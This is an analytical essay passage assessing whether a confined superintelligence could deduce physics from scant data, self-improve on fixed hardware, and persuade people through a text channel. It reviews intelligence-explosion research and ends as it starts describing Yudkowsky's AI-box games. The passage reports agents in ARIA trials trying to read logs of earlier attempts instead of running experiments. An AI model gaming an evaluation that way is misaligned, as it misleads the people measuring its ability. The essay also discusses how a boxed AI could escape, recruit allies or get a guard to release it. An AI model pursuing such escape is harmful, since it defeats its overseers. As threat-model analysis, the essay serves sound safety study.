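People sometimes told Yudkowsky that there must be a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data. He agrees, and says the limit is that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

The reason is simple. Suppose a reasoner is considering many theories, each of which predicts definitely whether the next bit will be a 1 or a 0. The theories that predict a 1 have a combined probability of p. If a 1 arrives, which has probability p, the reasoner can discard the theories that predicted a 0, whose share is 1 − p. If a 0 arrives, the share to discard is p. The expected loss is

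p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. A surprising bit can eliminate much more than half, but an observer can't rely on getting one.

The amount of information in the data limits what can be learned from it, but this limit is high. Twenty perfectly informative bits could single out one theory from a million, and a webcam produces millions of bits in a moment. Yudkowsky complains that people hear the word "bounded" and imagine a bound of a familiar size. He gives the example of a supernova, whose power is bounded but far too great for a fireproof suit to withstand.

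His standard of perfection is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of inference named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The method discards every program whose output does not match the data and uses the rest, in proportion to their weights, to predict what comes next. Nobody can carry it out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell whether a given program will ever produce any more output.

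We can still use it to test the claim about the apple. For two theories A and B and some data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D|A) / P(D|B)]

The first factor on the right is the odds before seeing the data. The second compares how strongly the two theories predicted the data. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for a world with general relativity is 500 bits longer than the one for a Newtonian world. General relativity then starts out 2^500 (about 3 × 10^150) times less likely. If both theories predict the same pixels in all three frames, the second factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. A thousand more frames on which the theories agree would not change them either.

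Both theories can become more probable at the expense of others, such as a theory in which apples float upwards. Solomonoff induction lists every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so general relativity is certainly among its hypotheses. For a real machine with limited computing power, thinking of the theory would be a great achievement, but Yudkowsky has a good argument that it is possible. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it, so a mind that explored enough mathematics could have the right equations ready.

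But the frames would give such a mind no reason to prefer those equations to Newton's. To overcome a deficit of 2^500, it would need data that general relativity predicts 2^500 times better than Newton's theory does. For an apple near the ground, the two theories differ by at most about one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is at most about a nanometre, and the webcam in my example could resolve only a millimetre, which is a million times larger.

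### The apple and the webcam

titotal, the blogger who played chess against Stockfish at odds, is also a computational physicist, and in 2023 wrote a long reply to the sentence about the apple. titotal reads it as a claim about evidence: after three frames, the superintelligence would rank Newtonian gravity near the top of its list, and after one picture of an apple and one of some grass, it would give general relativity a decent probability. That is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, and titotal admits that other readings are possible. But a monkey at a typewriter could also write down Newton's equations, and we would not say that the monkey had deduced them.

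titotal grants that the first few images would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two pictures, points near the middle of the red patch move further than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third picture brings in acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, because the frames are so strongly correlated: frame 2,001 of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on, in a dark room, also records an enormous number of useless bits. Yudkowsky's own statement of the limit allows for this, since he says that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version.

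A harder problem is that the causes are out of sight. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side move downwards, not towards each other. To someone who had never heard of the Earth, this would look like evidence against the theory. To save it, the AI would have to suppose that there is an unseen object some 10^25 times more massive than an apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. It would have easier explanations available, such as that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is in a spaceship accelerating upwards.

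The apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. titotal gets some of the numbers wrong here. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms with their centres half a metre apart, Newton's law gives

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Each apple therefore accelerates at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, more than ten times titotal's figure. In ten seconds it moves about 1.3 nanometres, compared with titotal's tenth of a nanometre. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, rather than the five days titotal gives. The conclusion still holds by a wide margin, because titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the pull of the other apple.

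The AI also could not remove the effect of wind by averaging over a vast number of videos. Two apples close together change the flow of air around them, which might push them very slightly towards each other. An AI that did not know what air was could not separate this push from gravity.

Physicists solve such problems by building equipment that isolates one cause at a time. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between lead balls in a laboratory, using balls of around 160 kilograms, a rod hanging from a thin wire that twisted under tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. As titotal says, nobody conducts such an experiment by accident.

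Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's takes even more data. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The difference is 43 arcseconds a century (titotal gives 38), or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a post by a theoretical physicist, points out that astronomers had known about this discrepancy for decades before Einstein explained it. Physicists also wanted a prediction of something new. General relativity predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggests, and Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues checked this during a solar eclipse in 1919.

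titotal concludes that "intelligence is not magic", because a deduction needs observations that are suited to the question. That seems right. It is also a limited conclusion, as titotal accepts: an AI might learn far faster than we do from the same experiments, and no real AI would have as little data as this one.

### More in the picture than the apple

Some of titotal's readers thought the superintelligence should study the light in the image rather than the apple's fall. The apple in titotal's picture had drops of water on it, which bend light, and a real photograph would also contain traces of the Sun's spectrum. From the behaviour of light, the superintelligence might work out Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, then special relativity, then general relativity. This is probably their best reply, because it is close to the route physicists took. titotal answered that a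 webcam records only three numbers per pixel, the brightness through a red, a green and a blue filter. Nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers, especially without knowing which wavelengths the filters let through.

Others pointed to the background, where shadows show the direction of the light and their blurred edges suggest a large and distant source. A reader who assumes that the world continues beyond the edge of the picture might not find an unseen planet so implausible. An inverse-square law is also a natural guess in three dimensions, since a sphere's surface area grows with the square of its radius. titotal agreed that the law would be worth considering but asked where the AI would see gravity vary with distance. Over a one-metre fall near the ground, gravity's strength changes by about three parts in ten million.

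titotal had played a trick on the readers, however. Both pictures came from computer graphics, and the software that made them contains neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. For titotal this settles the matter, because nobody can deduce a law from a picture that the law did not help to produce. A few readers disagreed even here. Somebody must have made the pictures, they argued, and most conceivable laws of physics would never give rise to anyone who makes pictures. A superintelligence could ask which simple laws lead to living things that build computers. It could in principle, but it would have to calculate which laws produce life, starting from nothing but the laws themselves.

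The most ambitious reply assumed unlimited computation. One reader guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory would fit into less than a kilobyte of code, while a few images contain megabytes. A reasoner close to the Solomonoff ideal would then have more than enough data. Another reader objected that a program that generates the images must specify more than the laws. It also needs a planet with apples on it, a camera in a particular place, and the way light becomes pixels, and that description is much longer than the laws. The ideal reasoner penalises every bit equally, so it might prefer a universe with more complicated laws in which the picture was easier to describe.

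The ideal reasoner is also far more capable than anything that could exist. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, and no physical machine could try every program of even 300 bits. There are 2^300 strings of that length, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real superintelligence would have to find good theories by some kind of insight, as Einstein did, and the mathematics of the ideal reasoner does not show how much insight is possible.

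One reader questioned whether Newton's theory is simpler than general relativity, since Einstein's field equations are short to a mind familiar with curved geometry, and flat space may seem simple only because we are used to it. titotal replied that Newtonian gravity needs far fewer symbols and is much easier to compute. The reader was right that ease of computation is the wrong standard here, since Solomonoff induction counts the length of a program and ignores its running time. But this does not show that a superintelligence could learn general relativity from the frames of a falling apple. If general relativity has the shorter program, it is favored over Newton's theory before the superintelligence sees any frames, and the frames don't change that. The superintelligence would then be right about gravity because of the assumptions it started with.

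The same reader declined to defend the claim about the third frame, because nothing he cared about depended on it. That is sensible, since an AI trained on human writing has already read about Cavendish and Mercury and does not need to rediscover gravity from a video. The strong claim depends on how well the AI would handle questions that people have not answered yet.

Quantum gravity, the problem of combining general relativity with quantum physics, is a good example. Science 2.0 notes that physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for it, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experimental evidence for choosing between them. An AI could add another framework and be in the same position as the superintelligence with its webcam. Something like this may already have happened. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that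 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an 83-page proposal for a theory of gravity in empty space, which he released in November 2026. The model processed about 400 million tokens for the project. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt. Even if the mathematics holds up, someone will have to find an observation that tests the theory.

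Current models are very good at the mathematical part. According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and some of its disagreements with the experts led them to find small errors in their solutions. But the answers followed from known physics, so the model did not have to discover a law.

### Can a machine repeat Einstein's discovery?

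In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more demanding test. Researchers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This is now known as the Einstein test.

General relativity is a problem for sceptics who think that new theories need a lot of new data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses it as a case of discovery from scarce observations. According to The Decoder's summary of the argument, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Newton's physics had passed extremely precise tests, and astronomers had blamed the oddity in Mercury's orbit on a hidden planet called Vulcan. A system that learned only by correcting its errors would have invented Vulcan too. Einstein started from the thought that a person in free fall does not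 feel gravity. He concluded that somebody inside a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration. This is why titotal's accelerating spaceship is such a good rival explanation for the falling apple.

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack the ability to make this kind of leap. A maximalist could accept that and still find support in Einstein's example, because a human brain made the leap with hardly any new data. But Einstein had a great deal of old data. He knew Maxwell's theory of light, the experiments behind it, and the result of centuries of observation that bodies of different mass fall at the same rate.

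For the same reason, even a clear pass on the Einstein test would tell us little about whether a machine could do the same from three frames of video. The books and journals of 1911 summarise a huge number of experiments. A pass would show that a machine can get from published evidence to a deep theory nobody has written down, which is closer to what an AI with a text channel would need to do. The testers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data. They would also have to word their questions carefully, since asking about gravity and acceleration together would give away part of the answer.

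Michael Hla has tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a language model that he trained on text from before 1900. Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, a short summary of an article in the Croatian magazine Bug, reports that the model failed to discover relativity or quantum physics. We should not read much into this, because the model may have failed because it reasons poorly, and a better mind might have succeeded with the same text.

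In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) doubt that the field is heading towards such discoveries. Early programs searched for explicit equations, but the most prominent recent ones predict the weather or the shapes of proteins without offering any law. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. General relativity belongs to the last category, where their entry for AI is a question mark. They think human incentives explain much of the trend towards prediction, because accurate predictions are useful immediately. Their survey is therefore better evidence about what people have chosen to build than about what a superintelligence could do.

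### Planets without gravity

A system can predict extremely well without having learned the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. The training data came to 20 billion tokens. On solar systems it had never seen, the model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a model explains, and 1 is perfect.)

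The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics during training. They trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a nonsensical formula in which force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. Each of the five samples produced a different formula. When the researchers gave a comparison model the planets' true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same method recovered Newton's law.

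In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found out what had gone wrong by using a simpler version of the task. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into thousands of numbered bins, so their model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead gave their model continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from its own small errors. When the model was given 100 earlier positions, it learned to represent orbits as ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had before Newton. It encoded the shape of the orbit almost exactly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, it encoded the force almost exactly (about 0.999).

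An ellipse and an inverse-square force describe the same orbit, so two theories fit the same data, as they did with the frames of the apple. Seeing more past positions even made the network's predictions more accurate. Which description it learned depended on an assumption the researchers built into it. That supports Yudkowsky in one way, because the right assumption let an ordinary network find the right quantity. But the researchers chose that assumption because they already knew that in Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the last two. They also had to know about force before they could look for it inside the network.

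An earlier program, from Cornell University, found conservation laws in the motion of pendulums. One reader took this as support for what Yudkowsky had written about superintelligence. Another objected that the researchers had chosen a system in which air resistance hardly mattered, measured the relevant variables and told the program to look for quantities that stay constant. Yudkowsky agreed with the objection.

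None of these networks is anything like a superintelligence. The one trained by Vafa and colleagues had 109 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which is tiny by current standards. A better reasoner might succeed where this network failed, but the failure does show that accurate prediction is poor evidence of understanding. We therefore could not conclude that an AI had discovered new physics just because it predicted a new phenomenon well.

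### Worlds with secret rules

It is hard to test whether a model can discover laws of nature when its training data already contains them. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, avoided this problem by inventing worlds with different laws. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five of them, for physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology and causal relationships. Each has about five rules that do not hold on Earth.

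ARIA built a system called Albert, in which copies of a language model divide the work. One explores the world, another proposes hypotheses, another picks the most useful one to test, and another runs the experiment. They repeat this for up to 24 hours, using three to six simulated instruments. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the causal rules but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of the other three worlds.

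These results are better than one would expect if language models could only repeat what they had read, and scores had risen sharply over the preceding six months. But the scores somewhat overstate the agents' ability. ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalize wrong rules. In early trials, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, and ARIA had to stop them. Simulated instruments also return results immediately, without the leaks and contaminated samples of a real laboratory.

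Prior knowledge could be a handicap in worlds like these. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) isolates this effect by building synthetic universes with evidence that is matched except that it agrees with familiar science in some cases and conflicts with it in others. A superintelligence that learned physics from our textbooks would need to be able to give up whatever the textbooks got wrong.

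Albert's success fits titotal's argument as well as Yudkowsky's, because Albert could run experiments. It could change one thing and see what happened, which nobody can do with a video of an apple. ARIA's test of the five worlds does not measure how few experiments would have been enough, but the limit on how far one bit can narrow the possibilities gives a rough idea of how many experiments intelligence could save. Suppose there are a million equally likely theories and each experiment has two possible results. A researcher who tests the theories one at a time will need about half a million experiments on average. A perfect researcher, who can always find an experiment that splits the remaining theories in half, will need 20. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the one before, those 20 will still take 20 months. At that point a better instrument would help more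 than a better mind, because if it could distinguish a thousand results, two experiments might be enough.

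## Becoming smarter without more hardware

An AI without laboratory instruments can still experiment on software. For example, it can test whether a different way of training neural networks works better by writing the program and running it on its own machines, without anyone's help.

The strong claim relies heavily on an AI being able to become smarter without more hardware. An AI with only a text channel has no money for more computers at the start, so if it lacks some skill at persuasion, hacking or engineering, it has to gain that skill by making better use of the machines it already runs on. An AI that was far beyond human level when people switched it on could skip this step. But in the usual maximalist story, including Kokotajlo's version, people build something less capable and it improves itself to superintelligence.

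*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", a feedback process in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate.

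More efficient software could let a confined AI run more copies of itself on the same machines, and a better design could make each copy more capable. The starting machines matter a great deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AIs reach expert level and cost about as much to run as today's. An AI that starts with that much hardware has a huge research staff from the outset, unlike one that starts on a single workstation.

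### Tools that improve tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that help improve one another and keep them secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson agreed that tools sometimes improve one another in a burst, but said these bursts usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

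Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart came closest to the UberTool plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Yet it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped the team much. He argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone who finds UberTool absurd should believe the same story about a small team of AIs.

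Yudkowsky focused mostly on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to the competitor or changes its structure. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, did not. A better mouse saves an engineer some time, but the engineer still thinks with the same brain. An AI that improves its own program becomes better at making the next improvement.

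This difference is real, but we can't tell from it how much better the next engineer will be. Hanson's point about small insights is also somewhat weaker in AI research, because millions of copies of an AI could both build and use their own software. It remains as strong for tools that have to work in hospitals or factories, where the small insights come from the people who use them.

### How far can thinking replace computing?

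Researchers cannot improve AI by thinking alone, because they have to test their ideas by running programs. Let K be the computing available for experiments, L the amount of thinking and Y the research output, and suppose that

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

When K and L are both 1, Y is also 1. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the term 0.5/L approaches zero and Y approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so even an unlimited number of geniuses would at most double the output.

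Economists often use another formula, called Cobb-Douglas, which here would be Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5. It has no cap. A hundred times as much thinking gives ten times the output, however little computing there is. At the other extreme, thinking might replace computing perfectly, so that Y = 0.5K + 0.5L. With K fixed at 1, the three formulas give very different results:

| Thinking (L) | Output with the cap | Cobb-Douglas | Perfect substitutes |
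|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 500.5 |

All three belong to one family:

Y = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The capped formula has σ = 0.5, and Cobb-Douglas is the limiting case σ = 1. When σ is below 1, output cannot exceed γ^(σ/(σ−1)) times K. With γ at one half, the cap is 2K when σ is 0.5, 16K when σ is 0.8, and 512K when σ is 0.9. A sceptic who shows that σ is below 1 has therefore shown that output is capped, but the cap could still be very high.

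*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing per employee, computing and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations, which would mean that computing is no great obstacle. They then changed one assumption and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

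The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about how large experiments must be. For the higher one, Whitfill and Wu assumed that a given amount of computing is equally useful to researchers whatever the size of the latest models. For the lower one, they assumed that experiments must grow along with the models. Under that assumption, each experiment became more expensive even though computing became cheaper, because training runs grew so fast.

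Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), however, cites a later estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

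An AI on a fixed set of machines would not have to do ever larger training runs, but it also could not increase the number of full-size experiments, so it would have to learn more from small ones. If a trial at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same machines can run a thousand times as many useful trials. Whitfill and Wu treat the benefit of such extrapolation as constant, but a superintelligence might be much better at it than people. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, though they may learn little from small trials about what works at the largest scales.

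Scientific research in general may be less tightly limited. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a Cobb-Douglas formula to combine cognitive and physical inputs to research. It gives the cognitive input an exponent of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of US spending on research and development. With physical inputs fixed, a thousand times as much thinking would then mean about 126 times as much research effort (1,000^0.7). But the 70 per cent figure describes laboratories where staff and equipment grew together, so it is weak evidence about a laboratory with a thousand times as much thinking and no more equipment.

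### What rewriting cannot supply

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues that self-modification alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion, because it cannot replace data. The paper starts from Nick Bostrom's formula, in which the growth rate of intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion.

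To find out how recalcitrance behaves, Benthall looked at prediction, which matters for nearly every goal. He treated a predictor as a machine that applies Bayes' rule, and asked what it could improve:

- **Accuracy:** it can calculate more exactly, but no better than perfectly.
- **Speed:** it can find faster methods, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior:** it cannot intelligently improve the beliefs it holds before seeing any data, because it would need data to know which way to change them.
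- **Data:** it can always benefit from better data, but has to get them from the world outside.

So to predict better, an AI would mainly need faster hardware and more informative data. Benthall thought policy should focus on who can obtain and store data. He accepted that his argument was not decisive.

The main weakness of the argument that nobody can improve on a perfect calculation is that this limit may be very far away. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI system from 2019, by a factor of about 700. The same argument was true in 2019, but it would have been a poor reason to expect little progress.

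An AI can also produce some kinds of data itself. Chan and colleagues point out that in mathematics and programming, models now generate their own attempts and learn from whether these succeed. This partly applies to AI research too, since an AI can measure a program's speed or test score by running it. Most biological data, however, has to come from outside the computer.

Benthall's argument therefore applies much more strongly to knowledge of the outside world than to self-improvement. By practising on its own machines, a confined AI might become a superb programmer without learning anything new about how a particular protein folds or what bribe a particular official would accept. Cunningham and colleagues include a similar split in one of their models, where the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms accelerate but the "broad" abilities that matter to the economy do not.

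### Harder ideas, more researchers

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Its intelligence would have to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. World population once seemed to be growing in the same explosive way, and in a famous 1960 model it became infinite in 2026.

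Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on it. Thorstad argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AIs will not remove it.

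He is probably right about that, but an AI that improves its own efficiency also gains researchers. Economists often describe progress with the equation

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and β, above zero, for ideas that get harder to find. If L stays constant, the growth rate of A falls over time, as Thorstad expects. But suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed set of machines. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many researchers, L rises in proportion to A, and

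dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β)

Growth now accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r, and the question is whether r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists other estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, at which progress would fizzle out. The estimates above 1 are the best reply to Thorstad, because they show that diminishing returns need not prevent an explosion. But an explosion might not last, since nobody knows whether r would stay above 1 as the easier improvements ran out.

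Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is hard to answer in the same way. If the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time can become arbitrarily fast but the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect similar bottlenecks to cause "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its software that are easy to test and then stalls on the rest. But even one spurt could matter a great deal, since an AI that became ten times as efficient might have the skills to get more hardware.

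Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows slowly compared with computing is weaker. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains, for instance in the Elo ratings of chess programs. But in the Elo formula, every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, so whether progress looks slow depends on whether it is measured in ratings or odds.

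Tadepalli's work from late October 2026 is the newest test of whether software alone could cause an explosion. He separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, with no additional AI researchers. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. He estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide ranges that include values below 1. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, which he stresses is not the probability of an explosion.

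His model includes a fixed number of human researchers who do whatever AI cannot, but an AI on its own would have nobody to do those tasks. A true superintelligence could do them all, so only the efficiency condition would still have to be met, and it held in 56 per cent of the draws. His model also leaves out the computing needed to run experiments and train new models, and a confined AI would have to do both on the machines it uses to think.

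Training also takes time. Ord calls the length of one round of the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that capability cannot become infinite in a finite period unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A long generation time gives people a chance to notice the growth, but it doesn't keep the growth small. If capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five rounds. If each round took three months, about as long as a large training run takes now, the five rounds would last fifteen months.

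### AI research at the AI companies

By late 2026 there was some practical evidence on this question. Chan and colleagues, who include senior scientists and executives from OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months.

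The companies measured all this themselves, and outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic sorted its research into 378 kinds of task to calculate how much of it AI does, but published only the totals. Lines of code and computing bills measure activity, which may not be progress. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

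Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. On that assumption, a given percentage increase in effort eventually brings the same percentage increase in efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 6.5 points must also multiply research effort by 2.7, so each point must raise effort by about 15 per cent.

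Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9 per cent, and they conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points, and its engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

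The fourfold figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and the engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not the model whose score the calculation uses. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI made them less productive. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over the whole period, and the benefit of each extra point seems to be rising. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

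None of this tested AI on a fixed set of machines. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the leading laboratories' staff two- to threefold. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli relies on an estimate that better algorithms account for only 46 per cent of the horizon's growth. On that estimate, better algorithms alone would have doubled it about every nine months. The people who found those algorithms also had more computing for experiments every year.

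Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold a year for basic training to tenfold for the whole process of building a model, but some of that progress may depend on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for basic training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate this dependence with an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. Better algorithms then help until their quality matches the available compute. Beyond that point, they help only if compute also grows. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger computers because they kept getting larger computers. A confined AI would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that improve results on the hardware it already has,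 though nobody knows how many of these exist.

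## Winning people over through a text channel

However capable an AI makes itself, it cannot pour a chemical or tighten a bolt through a text channel, so its first way to act on the physical world would be through the people who read its messages. In most versions of the strong claim, it gets everything else through them, because somebody has to rent the laboratory or plug in the extra machines.

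Arguments about whether an AI could win people over through text tend to conflate four kinds of influence. The AI might change someone's opinion. It might persuade them to do something small, such as give a signature or a donation. It might recruit an ally who helps for months and carries on when friends object. Or it might get someone to act against their own strong interests, for example by risking prison.

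Changing someone's opinion has no physical effect unless that person acts on it, so the takeover argument needs at least one lasting ally, or many small actions by people who don't know what they are contributing to. In Aaronson's example of a laboratory that makes nanobots, the staff don't need to hold any unusual opinion, because they think they are filling an order. An AI would need people to act against their own strong interests mainly when its plan requires them to break a rule they care about. The clearest case is a guard who has resolved never to let the AI out.

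### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky began to act out this case in 2002. People often told him that a dangerous AI would be safe on sealed hardware with one text link to its programmers, because the programmers could always say no. He replied that a mind far smarter than ours could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He offered to play the AI in a private online chat, with the other person as the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. They would talk for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper hadn't released him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay them $10.

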